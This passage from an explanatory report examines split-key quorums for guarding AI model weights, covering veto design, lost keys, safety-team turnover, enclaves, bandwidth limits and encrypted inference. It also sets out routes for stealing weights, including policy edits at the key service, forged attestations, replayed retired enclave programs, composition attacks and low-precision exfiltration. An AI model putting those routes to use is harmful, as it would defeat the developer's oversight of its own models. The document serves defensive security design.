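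A developer needs some way to appoint deputies for executives who are away. If the dealer issues the deputy a new share, from a sixth point on the line, an executive and their own deputy count as two executives and need only an officer to complete the quorum. If the deputy gets a copy of the executive's existing share, the two count only once, because two copies of the same point don't determine a line. The copy is safer in this respect, but nobody can tell from the share whether the executive or the deputy used it.

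Simmons worked on a more demanding version of the problem. A commander wants any two of twelve officers at a missile battery to be able to launch if an attack destroys headquarters, but even all twelve together must not be able to launch in normal times. In a prepositioned scheme, the officers receive their pieces in advance, but the pieces are useless until the commander sends one more.

A developer could adapt this idea by giving a deputy the executive's share with a random number added. The deputy's piece would reveal nothing about the share until the deputy received the random number. Whoever kept that number would decide when the deputy could act, so the executive's assistant should not keep it.

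Withdrawing the authority is harder. To restore the original control without replacing the officers' pieces, Simmons wanted both the activating piece and the launch code to change after every delegation, even if nobody had used the delegated authority. A missile can store a list of codes and move to the next one. For model weights, a developer would have to change the key and re-encrypt terabytes of data each time an executive returned from leave. The developer might do without deputies, since any two of the five executives are enough.

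### Which officer agreed, and to what

The three officers hold identical halves, so a successful decryption doesn't show which of them took part. If the weights later turn up on a criminal's server, each officer can truthfully say that either of the other two could have supplied the same half. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system, and the three officers form what they call a "protection group", a principal that several individuals may use.

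The dealer can avoid identical halves by making a separate split for each officer. With the key 7, the first officer might hold 4, the second 9 and the third 1, while the executives' matching halves would be 3, 9 and 6. Each executive would hold three shares, one from each split, or about 96 bytes in total for a real key. The device that combines the shares would need an input identifying which officer's split to use, and could record it.

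Separate splits also make departures easier. When an officer leaves, the executives destroy their shares of that officer's split. As long as no two of these shares survive, the departed officer's half is useless, and the company can keep the same key and encrypted file. But the record would identify only the half, not the person who used it. To link the half to a person, the company needs a device that checks its owner's identity and keeps a log, which brings back some of the trust in software that splitting the key was meant to remove.

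The key doesn't record the reason for a request either. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access. A prescript discourages abuse by leaving room for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. "One security officer plus two executives" is presumably a prescript, meant to make the officer consider whether the destination is secure and the executives consider whether the company needs another copy there. But 4 + 3 is still 7 if nobody considers either question, so the quorum doesn't enforce the judgement that the rule was meant to require.

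Li and colleagues borrow an example from Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security, in which a company buys goods in four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, checking the delivery against the invoice, and authorising payment. The company might require at least three people for the four steps, and forbid the person who places the order from authorising the payment. Clark and Wilson argued that different people have to confirm different parts of a transaction because a computer usually can't observe the outside world. Someone who has seen what arrived at the warehouse then has a chance to catch a false invoice.

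Key holders have no such division of labour unless the developer adds one. All three do the same thing, supplying a share of the key, and the two executives may rely on the officer to have read the request while the officer relies on them. To get the benefit that Clark and Wilson described, the developer would have to give each person something different to verify and keep that person's share unavailable until the verification is complete.

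The order of approvals is lost too, because 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3. A company may want the officer's security review to come first, so that the executives can read it before they decide. Li and Wang describe a company that shares classified documents with business partners. Its security officer decides only that at least two managers must take part. A system designer then builds a workflow in which nobody can retrieve a document until two different managers have approved the request. Their scheme sets the order in the workflow, not in the policy, so a developer that converts only the policy into a split key loses it.

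A quorum could record the reason for access by using its split key to sign a statement of the model, destination and purpose. A machine holding the decryption key would check the signature and release the key only for that destination. The signed statement would be hard to forge and easy to audit. But that machine's administrator could bypass the quorum, as with an approval workflow, because the machine would hold the whole decryption key.

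## Does a mandatory safety-team key give the safety team a veto?

An AI developer could give its safety team a say over a model by requiring a key share from the team in every quorum. Executives could then never access the weights without help from at least one member. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on how many members have to agree, since they will often disagree with each other. It also depends on what the members know when they receive a request, and on who appoints them.

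### The head, any member or a majority

Suppose the executives have agreed to a request and need only the safety team's half of the key. The company may require agreement from the head of safety, any one team member, or a majority of the five-member team. To enforce the first rule, the dealer can give the team's half to the head alone. For the second, the dealer can copy it to all five members. For the third, the dealer can encode it in a random parabola and give each member one point. Any three points determine the parabola, so any three members can recover the half.

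| Who must agree | Refusals needed to stop access | Members the requester must win over |
|---|---|---|
| The head of safety | 1 (the head) | 1 (the head) |
| Any one member | 5 | 1 |
| A majority of the team | 3 | 3 |

A memo could describe all three rules as "safety sign-off". But if any one member can agree for the team, the most permissive member decides, as with the three security officers. If only the head can, the other four members have no power.

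Suppose each of the team's five members would recognise and refuse a dangerous request four times out of five, independently of the others. A head deciding alone would stop 80% of dangerous requests. A majority rule would stop 94%, because a request is still refused if two members wrongly approve it. If any one member can approve, a request is stopped only when all five refuse, which happens 33% of the time. The 94% is probably too high, since five colleagues who read the same misleading report will tend to make the same mistake.

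The majority rule is also less vulnerable to absences. If each member, including the head, is available on 90% of days, at least three of the five are available on 99% of days.

### What a lost key cost the cryptographers

Requiring all five members to agree would let any one of them stop access. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic society for cryptographers, used a unanimous rule for its 2025 leadership election. Three trustees each held part of the key that decrypted the result, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

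Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost their key. Nobody could compute the result, so the society voided the election and held a "second run" (IACR, 2025) from 21 November to 20 December. According to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the society lowered the threshold for the rerun to two of three trustees and promised them clearer written procedures. The trustee who had lost the key resigned, and the society appointed a replacement.

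The new threshold removed the protection the old one was meant to provide, since two trustees could now collude. As a rough illustration, if each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the society loses about 3% of its elections when it needs all three trustees and about 0.03% when it needs two. If each trustee also has a 1% chance of being willing to cheat, all three are willing in one election in a million, but at least two are willing in about 300 in a million.

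A commenter on Schneier's post preferred requiring three of five trustees. On the same assumptions, lockouts and successful collusion would each occur in about ten elections in a million. Adding two people to a small committee can therefore make both much less likely.

The society lost about five weeks. A developer that locked itself out of its only copy of a model's weights would have to train the model again, so it would want a backup of any share that nobody else could replace, such as the head of safety's.

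A lost share looks just like a refusal, so a developer can't fully protect a strict veto against loss without also creating a way to overrule it. The election's public page showed two uploads and one gap, and it would have looked the same if the third trustee had declined. If any three of five company directors can restore the head of safety's share from a backup after a fire, they can also restore it after the head has refused a request. The head could instead keep a second card in a safe that nobody else can open, but this would only cover a broken card, not the head's death or a resignation on bad terms.

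### Why an objection changes nothing once a quorum exists

The majority rule avoids most of this difficulty because the team can still act after losing two shares. It also means the team can act when two members object.

Those two members can't register their objection through the key, because a split key can enforce only monotone rules. The lecture slides *Secret Sharing* build access structures from AND and OR alone, and an objection would also need NOT.

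More advanced cryptography would not help, because an objector can only withhold a share, and that stops access only when the others can't complete the key without it. If three of five members' shares are enough to complete the key while the other two are on holiday, the same three can run the same calculation when those two object.

Nor does a successful decryption show that anybody refused, so the company would have to record the votes somewhere else.

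### Giving objections some force

Cryptographers have nevertheless designed schemes in which a "no" has a mathematical effect. Albrecht Beutelspacher's *How to Say "No"*, presented at Eurocrypt 1989, uses geometry to construct threshold schemes in which a large enough minority can veto. Later cryptographers used techniques from error-correcting codes, which normally repair garbled messages, to add a similar veto to Shamir's scheme.

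A toy version shows both the idea and its weakness. Take the earlier example in which the key is 7, arithmetic is modulo 11, and three people hold the shares 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can recover the key. Now suppose each person also has a "no" card with a false share on it, and a device collects one card from everybody and fits a curve through all three points:

- If all three agree, the device computes 3·10 − 3·2 + 5 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11.
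- If the third person objects with a false share of 6, it computes 3·10 − 3·2 + 6 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11. The file stays unreadable.

But the first two people can still recover the 7 from their own shares without the device, so the veto works only while everybody has to use the device.

A developer can make the device necessary by giving it a share, which it would contribute only after polling every member of the safety team and receiving too few objections to block access. This brings back an administrator who can change the program, as in the approval workflow, but it is still safer than a workflow alone. An administrator who deletes the objection check gets only the device's share and still needs a quorum of people, and a quorum that wants to ignore an objector needs the administrator. However, the weights could be locked permanently if the device breaks, and every spare device is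 another place from which somebody could steal the share.

A waiting period uses the same arrangement with a timer added. When a quorum approves a request, the device notifies the whole safety team and holds back its own share for, say, 72 hours. If nobody objects in that time, the device releases its share, which completes the key.

Under a waiting period, a member who is ill or never hears of a request lets it through by default, whereas a rule that required that member's share would block it. Somebody who wants to avoid scrutiny could file the request on the last working day before Christmas, or interfere with the notices. The developer could start the waiting period only when every member has acknowledged the notice, but any member could then stall a request by not acknowledging it.

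The company also has to decide what an objection does. If a single objection is final, every member has a veto, and one stubborn person can stop the company from using its own model. A softer rule would require two objections to block a request, or let one objection suspend it until a board committee has heard both sides. In the second case, the company may want the committee to have the last word, but the safety team would have only a right to delay the request and be heard.

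A waiting period suits exports and new releases much better than restarts. A three-day delay matters little before a company copies the weights to a partner's data centre, but it would be intolerable after a power cut that left customers without the model. A developer that wants a waiting period for exports and releases but quick restarts would need different keys for them, or at least different encrypted copies. Since either rule would then unlock the same model, the weights would be only as safe as the weaker rule makes them.

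### What a key holder needs in order to judge

The usefulness of a veto depends on how well its holder can judge each request. A member who receives the message "Decrypt model X: approve or refuse?" has almost no basis for a decision, because the same decryption could be for a safety test, a product launch or a copy for a foreign subsidiary.

Election trustees only have to check that they are decrypting the right votes, decrypt them, and keep control of their own keys. Even so, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) found that trustees "rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities". A safety-team member has a much harder task, because they must judge whether the requested use is safe, and no protocol can settle that by checking a file.

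To answer it, the member first needs the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, preferably including some that the requesting team did not run. Running those tests takes computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined, and publicly committed 20% of its computing resources to the problem. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received the promised resources. A safety team without enough computing power to run its own tests would depend on other people's results, however many key shares its members held.

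The member also needs time to review each request. Twenty requests a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours, and people with that workload soon approve requests without reading them, as people in other fields have done. A developer that wants real review should probably reserve the safety team's share for a few decisions a month and leave routine access to other key holders.

Finally, the member needs to know the purpose of the request and have some assurance that approval covers only that purpose. The signed statement described earlier could provide both, provided nobody tampers with the machine that checks it. The member's device also needs protection, because a hacker who controls it can display a harmless request while using the share for a different one.

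A member who lacks these things can witness a decryption, and perhaps take the blame for it, but can't review it.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

A rule that requires a safety-team member also assumes that the company has a safety team and that people agree on who belongs to it. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024. It has not described any of those teams as holding a key share, so this history is evidence only about how long a team named in such a rule might last.

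OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help it achieve its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Leike criticized the company, saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

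That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world could handle AI that equals or surpasses human intellect. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, expecting to have more impact from outside. The team's economic researchers moved under the chief economist, and Quartz reported that the rest would join other teams.

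In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. The company attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company. In a statement quoted in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI described the team as "a support function", so the team would have been an odd choice of key holder even if it had still existed.

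The changes of summer 2026 affected people who might more plausibly hold a safety key. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, left in July, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese in her new post as VP of Research and Safety, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three more departures that summer: the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of AI safety teams.

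In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

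Suppose OpenAI had required a key share from "a member of the Preparedness team". Both sides agree that senior staff are now each responsible for a separate subject, but they disagree about whether those people make up a team. It would therefore be unclear from the rule whether the leader for cybersecurity qualified. Cryptography would not resolve this, because a share works for whoever holds it. Former members could keep using their shares to complete quorums from their new posts.

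OpenAI's stated reason has some merit, because safety staff who work alongside the researchers may see test results earlier and understand the models better, which a key holder needs in order to judge. But they may also find it harder to refuse. When one executive runs both research and safety, a safety team member who withholds a share from a research project may be holding up their own manager's work. Integration can therefore make the safety team's key holders better informed but less independent, and a company that wants the team to have a veto should care about that independence.

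A developer can protect the role a little by specifying the key holders' qualifications instead of their team, and by letting somebody outside the research organisation appoint them. But it can't make the list of key holders permanent, because people leave. In *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, Desmedt and Jajodia (1997) studied how to pass shares of an existing key to a different set of quorums, which need not include the safety team. Who may dismiss a key holder or order new shares depends on how much power the chief executive has. If a company dissolves its safety team and gives the team's shares to nobody, a strict rule requiring those shares locks the weights. The company will want replacement key holders within days, and how much of the veto survives will depend on who appoints them.

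## What does a quorum still control after the weights are decrypted?

Key holders can stop a decryption by withholding their shares, but they have no comparable way to stop what somebody does with the weights afterwards. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, so a model that serves customers all day is decrypted all day. While it is decrypted, its protection depends on the hardware, software and network around it. A quorum can influence these by choosing what to unlock or sign. A few methods make every answer from the model depend on several parties, but they are still far too slow for ordinary use of large models.

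### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to run a model in a new data centre, and the developer has split the decryption key so that using it requires one security officer and two executives. The engineer files a request stating the model, destination, reason and end date. No machine holds the key yet. A digital signature on the request would expose any later change to its wording, but the key holders have to trust their screens to show them that wording, and nothing ensures that the stated reason is true.

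When one officer and two executives approve, the mathematics guarantees that no two of them could have unlocked the key without the third. The developer still has to trust that only the owners of the key shares control the devices holding them, and nothing makes the owners think before they approve.

The key now has to reach the machines that will run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper written by an AI security company together with the developer, sends it to a hardware enclave. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. The release takes four steps:

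1. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the service that holds the key.
2. It sends a signed attestation, which contains fingerprints of its software and a newly generated public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprints.
4. The key service encrypts the weights key under the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can read it.

Encryption protects the key in transit, but an attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signed it. It identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless.

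The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, and the chips use them to process users' text. Cryptography no longer protects the weights from the program. If a bug makes the program send its memory out over the network, the three approvals can't prevent the weights from leaking.

A quorum of three people might spend ten minutes approving a cluster that then runs the model for 30 days. They can refuse the next start-up, but their shares don't let them end the current run or limit what anyone asks the model to do.

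When the session ends, the program should erase the key and the weights from memory. No calculation can prove that every copy is gone, so the developer again relies on the program and the hardware. Encrypting the weights again under a new key is the remedy for old shares, but it doesn't stop someone who copied the decrypted weights from using them.

### The exact guarantee

Secret sharing guarantees that people who can't form a quorum learn nothing about the key from their shares. In symbols, for every possible key k and every set of shares s that such a group might hold,

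P(key = k | shares = s) = P(key = k).

In the earlier example, the share 10 left all eleven possible secrets equally likely.

The guarantee doesn't cover unencrypted copies of the weights, and training normally produces some. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside an enclave. A thief may also take the encrypted file and keep it, hoping to steal the key later or that someone will find a way to break the encryption.

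The guarantee also covers only what people can learn from their shares. An administrator of the serving machines who can read the key or the weights from memory doesn't need a share. Nor does the guarantee limit how often a quorum uses the key, or why.

### Tying the key to one machine and one program

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key service releases the key only to enclaves listed in its policy. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights. Their example is a hacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and gains decryption access with one simple edit to the policy. Putting a quorum's approval, or any other approval workflow, in front of the key service wouldn't prevent this attack.

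The developer could instead have each key holder's device check the enclave. The enclave would send its attestation to all three devices. Each device would compare the fingerprints with those in the signed request and, if they matched, encrypt its share under the enclave's public key. Only the enclave could combine the shares, and a hacker who changed the rules on one device would get only that device's share.

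The signed request could specify the encrypted file, the program, the chips and the end date, all of which a machine can check. A machine can't check a purpose such as "for safety testing" in the same way, because the same program can serve both testers and customers.

An end date could also give the key holders some power while the model is running. Suppose the program erases the key and the weights after 24 hours unless a quorum renews its approval. The three security officers, who are a blocking set under this rule, could shut the model down within a day by withholding their approval. The program would need a clock that the machine's administrator can't turn back. The daily renewals would probably become routine, so the power would matter mostly in a crisis.

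The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype with a related control, which the institute built with the start-up Mithril Security. A model's owner leases it to a borrower, who runs it in an enclave. The owner receives reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does and has an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The prototype ran on Intel processors, and its makers said it wasn't necessarily deployable as it stood, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

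Enclaves and split keys are in some tension. For its two highest security levels, RAND wants the weights key generated and stored inside the enclave. But people who hold shares of a split key can combine them on any laptop, outside the enclave. Keeping the key in the enclave prevents this, but then the quorum is only a condition in the enclave's program. A developer could keep both protections by encrypting the weights twice, once under a split key and once under the enclave's own key, though this would add another way to lose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key made inside one may have to stay in the memory of a machine that never shuts down.

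An enclave program retired because of a flaw can still produce a genuine attestation, since the attestation correctly identifies the old version. If the key service's administrators forgot to withdraw that version's permission, an attacker can start it and request the key. Requiring fresh shares for every start makes this harder, provided the key holders' devices have a current list of withdrawn versions.

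### What the chips can't yet do

All these measures assume that a chip can keep out the people who run the machine around it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists several ways current AI chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't control memory isolation or code verification themselves, but rely on an enclave in the computer's main processor. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks. A quorum is partly meant to guard against insiders, and insiders at a data centre have physical access to the machines.

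Another gap leaves room for what the draft calls composition attacks. An attacker who controls the surrounding computer may be able to extract the weights by arranging approved chip operations in a certain order, even if each operation is harmless on its own, such as copying a block of numbers or adding two blocks together. The task force suggests two remedies. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these leaks anything. The draft does not settle whether either remedy is practical for training and research, or whether suitable chips will be available in time.

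Adding key holders does not help if the attestation is false. An attacker who steals the private key that signs attestations can forge one that every key holder's device will accept.

### Code that a quorum has signed

If an approval names a particular program, the key holders need a way to know what that program does. Reading its source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same result whoever runs it. The security officer's staff and the executives' engineers could each build the program separately and compare fingerprints before the quorum signs. This would let the key holders verify the program independently, which they can't do just by supplying a share.

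This suits a program that only runs finished models. The same enclave program can load many models and may not change often, so a quorum might have to review it only a few times a year. Research is harder to control this way, because researchers change their code constantly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans interactive programming inside a Weight Enclave, its term for an isolated network of machines with direct access to the weights. All code must be tested and signed before it enters. Experiments written by AI models run on machines without direct access to the weights.

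The restriction would slow down researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to its weights. A developer might let these researchers sign their own code to avoid the delay, but the quorum would then no longer control what runs near the weights.

### Limits on what leaves the building

Even if every other protection fails, a thief still has to move a very large file. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound data in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It wants to lower the limits until stealing a model before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise broken into its systems.

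A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills two terabytes. Copying it out through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes per token, so the limit need not interfere with serving customers. A thief who stored the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, could copy them out in about six days, and the copy would probably still work well.

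The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware to enforce the bandwidth limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. It also suggests ways to reduce the bandwidth needed, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave.

An outbound limit does not stop people from misusing a model inside the data centre. Someone who uses an unguarded model there to design a weapon needs to take out only the answer, which may be a few kilobytes long.

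### Making use itself depend on several parties

In a different approach, no single party ever has a complete, usable model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, asked whether several parties could share a model so that each "has to consent to every forward (inference) and backward pass (training)". Any party could then stop a running model by withdrawing its consent, which it can't do by withholding its share of a decryption key once the weights are decrypted.

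The simplest method is to split the model. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob the rest, Alice processes the input and sends her results to Bob, who finishes the calculation. This requires little extra computation, but each party has some of the model's actual weights and can try to train a replacement for the rest. To measure how hard that is, Martic and colleagues trained image classifiers, reset one part at a time, and retrained them with full access to the original training data. Restoring the original performance took about 40% of the original training, and reaching somewhat lower performance often took much less. The number of missing weights made little difference.

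If the same proportion held for GPT-4, whose reported training cost was $78 million, Alice or Bob could complete the model for about $31 million. That cost would deter most individuals but not a rival company or a state. The figure is an upper limit because the experiments tried only a few ways of retraining.

Model splitting is also a poor fit for rules such as "any two of three". For any two holders to have the whole model between them, each layer must be held by at least two of the three, so the holders must have at least two-thirds of the model each on average. A holder acting alone would then need to reconstruct, on average, at most a third of the model, whereas a single share of a split key reveals nothing about the key.

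*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) updates the idea for language models that many volunteers run together. The method is meant to stop a participant from collecting every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. It changes neighbouring parts in ways that cancel out. As a simplified example, suppose one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, which makes 30. After an update, they multiply by 12 and 2.5, which still makes 30. But the old first part and the new second part make only 15.

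Real updates use random matrices. On language models with about half a billion and one billion weights, an update every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. Training mismatched parts to work together took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch. The protection fails if one group obtains all the parts from the same moment, so it assumes that no group controls more than a small fraction of the machines. Inside a company, one operations team often runs all the machines. A safety team would need its own servers and administrators to have a real veto of this kind.

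### Computing on shares or on encrypted weights

Secure multi-party computation runs the model without giving anyone a readable part of it. It splits every weight into shares, as Shamir's scheme splits a key, and the parties calculate with their shares. Suppose a weight is 7, again modulo 11, and two parties hold 4 and 3, so that neither sees the 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, one party calculates 4·2 = 8 and the other 3·2 = 6. The results add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same as 7·2. Other steps, such as multiplying two secret numbers or comparing them, require the parties to exchange messages, and a language model needs an enormous number of these steps.

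Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. If several parties hold shares of the decryption key, nobody can read the answer until enough of them take part. In both methods, the parties' computers would have to take part automatically, because people can't approve every word by hand. But a party whose share is necessary can switch off its computer at any time.

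The obstacle is the extra computing, which Martic and colleagues (2018) put at more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) says that even the best methods for encrypted deep learning ran about 100 times slower. That figure now looks much too low for large language models.

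Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. The largest model that anyone had run with conventional full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that dates from 2024. From published measurements, they projected the time that larger models would need for each token:

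| Method | Measured, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a dealer who prepares random data | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

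An unprotected model with 70 billion weights needs tens of milliseconds per token, so the slowdown is 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. With the fastest method in the table, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours. This excludes preparation, for which the dealer has to supply about 1.4 terabytes of data per query.

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that processing an encrypted 128-token prompt with an eight-billion-weight model took 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

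However, neither result solves the quorum's problem, because a quorum is supposed to protect the weights from the developer's own staff, including those who run the server, as well as from customers. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypting a model's weights and encrypting its users' questions. Fan and colleagues encrypt only the questions, and their server holds the weights unencrypted. In their review, Das and colleagues report that 49 of the 62 systems protect the model as well as the input, but they define protecting the model as hiding it from the customer.

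### Two organisations and one enclave

Hardware enclaves add far less overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks that measured it at below 7%. An enclave can also require several parties to agree on a particular use, if it runs only programs that all of them have approved. Reuel and colleagues called this approach hypothetical in 2024, but a small trial had tested it by the end of that year.

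*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions, in a set-up designed to keep each side's material secret from the other. Both sides had to approve the test program, and the enclave issued certificates showing that it had run nothing else. The test took less than two hours once the material was in place. The trial did not put real secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work.

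The trial also suggests when a quorum can enforce the purpose of a request. Engineers can write "Run these questions and report the score" as a complete program, so a quorum that approves the program also approves its purpose. But a program that answers customers has to accept whatever they type, so a quorum that approves it can't know what they will ask.

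## What has the two-person rule achieved, and when has it failed?

The two-person rule is older than secret sharing. The US armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons and cipher keys, hospitals apply it to medicines, and the operators of the internet's naming system combine it with a cryptographic quorum. In the military version, the second person watches the first and steps in if something goes wrong. A split key provides only part of the rule's protection, because it only requires the second person to agree beforehand.

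### Two people who watch each other

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear safety, states that the two-person rule aims to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do something wrong. It calls the areas where the rule applies "no-lone zones".

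The instruction requires each team member to have a reliability certificate, training, an assignment to the task and enough knowledge to spot a mistake promptly. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team, and nobody with access to the government's secret file on how somebody might set off a weapon without authority can join one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) repeats the second ban. The reason for it is presumably that an ordinary partner would struggle to notice what such a person was doing.

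A member who sees a wrong act must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop it. This duty lasts until authorised staff relieve the team or the weapon is secure. The rule is violated if somebody alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if no damage was done. A brief loss of sight is acceptable if it creates no such opportunity. In a larger team, one member may use a lavatory inside the zone, provided the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

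Two executives who approve a decryption from their phones satisfy a rule that requires two people, but the engineer at the machine is still alone, or in the Air Force's terms, a lone individual in a no-lone zone. A key share also works for a holder who couldn't recognize a wrong act.

Even missile launch keys depend on physical presence to enforce the two-person rule. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an entry on a reference site about nuclear command, explains that American silos have two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. Key shares lack this protection, because one person holding both cards can insert them in turn.

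The Air Force lets split knowledge replace a watcher in one situation. During some maintenance at missile sites, after a team has removed the critical components from the launch control centre, one qualified person may guard a certain door alone, provided that two combination locks secure it and nobody knows both combinations. If the guard knows one of them, the maintenance team must also fit a numbered wire seal and confirm the number with somebody off site. The team must not keep spare seals on site, so that it can't secretly replace a broken one.

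This works because the door only has to stay shut. Encrypted weights similarly only have to stay encrypted, so a split key protects them well without anybody watching. Once the door is open or the weights are decrypted, the Air Force's approach would be to put two competent people in the room.

### Code locks for weapons in other people's hands

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until somebody enters a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied troops worked near the weapons and a few American custodians guarded them. Two-person teams offered little protection if a whole unit seized a weapon, but the lock was meant to stop people who had the weapon from using it without authority.

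Encrypted weights are like a locked warhead, which is useless to a thief without the code. But the lock doesn't restrain people who have the code, so the U.S. Air Force keeps the equipment that handles the codes under the two-person rule too, or in secure storage. Its doctrine classes the locks as mechanical measures and the two-person rule as a measure for monitoring personnel. Both restrain the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders, but not the president, who has sole authority to order nuclear use.

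Official texts make only modest claims for these measures. According to the Department of Defense manual, coded devices "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts", which gives guards time to respond. The department's 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it won't happen.

An organisation can also make a working lock useless if the lock gets in its way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that the code wouldn't slow a launch. The Air Force denies having used such a code.

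### Walker and Snowden

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until his arrest in 1985. His job gave him access to the key lists, and he could photograph them when nobody was looking. The military responded with a rule called two-person integrity, which required two people to be involved in storing and handling its most sensitive keying material so that no custodian could be alone with it. A safe with two locks can enforce much of this rule, because the material spends most of its time in storage.

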